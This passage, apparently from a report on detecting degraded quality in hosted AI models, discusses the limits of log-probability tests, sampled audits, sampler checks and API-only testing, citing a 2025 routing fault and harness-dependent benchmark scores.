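The tests that compare probabilities or choices are useful because they can detect changes far too small for any user to notice, but that sensitivity also makes an alarm poor evidence that quality has fallen. Moving a model to new chips may shift its log probabilities without making the replies worse, and a change that improves the model will also set off the alarm.

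Outside audits can also miss faults that matter to users. When Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an audit of 250 requests would have included only two misdirected ones on average, and none at all 13% of the time. Two odd answers would have gone unnoticed among the rest. At the peak of 16%, the same audit would have included about 40. These figures assume that every request was equally likely to be misdirected. But because the routing was sticky, a tester with one account might have reached the correct servers every time, however many requests they sent.

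A log-probability test can also miss a broken sampler, because a service might report the right probabilities and still draw the wrong token. Testing the drawn tokens is more likely to reveal the fault, but a bug that appears only with certain batch sizes could still be too rare to detect.

Tests through the API also bypass the harness, which can greatly affect performance. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models consistently scored higher in OpenAI's Codex tool than in a bare command-line harness, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. API tests would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which Willison (2026) pointed out were not caused by the models themselves.

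A tester could also run a benchmark and track the model's probabilities side by side. If both changed on the same day, the tester would have a date to investigate. They could then use the expensive benchmark runs to compare replies from just before and just after that date, if someone had saved them.
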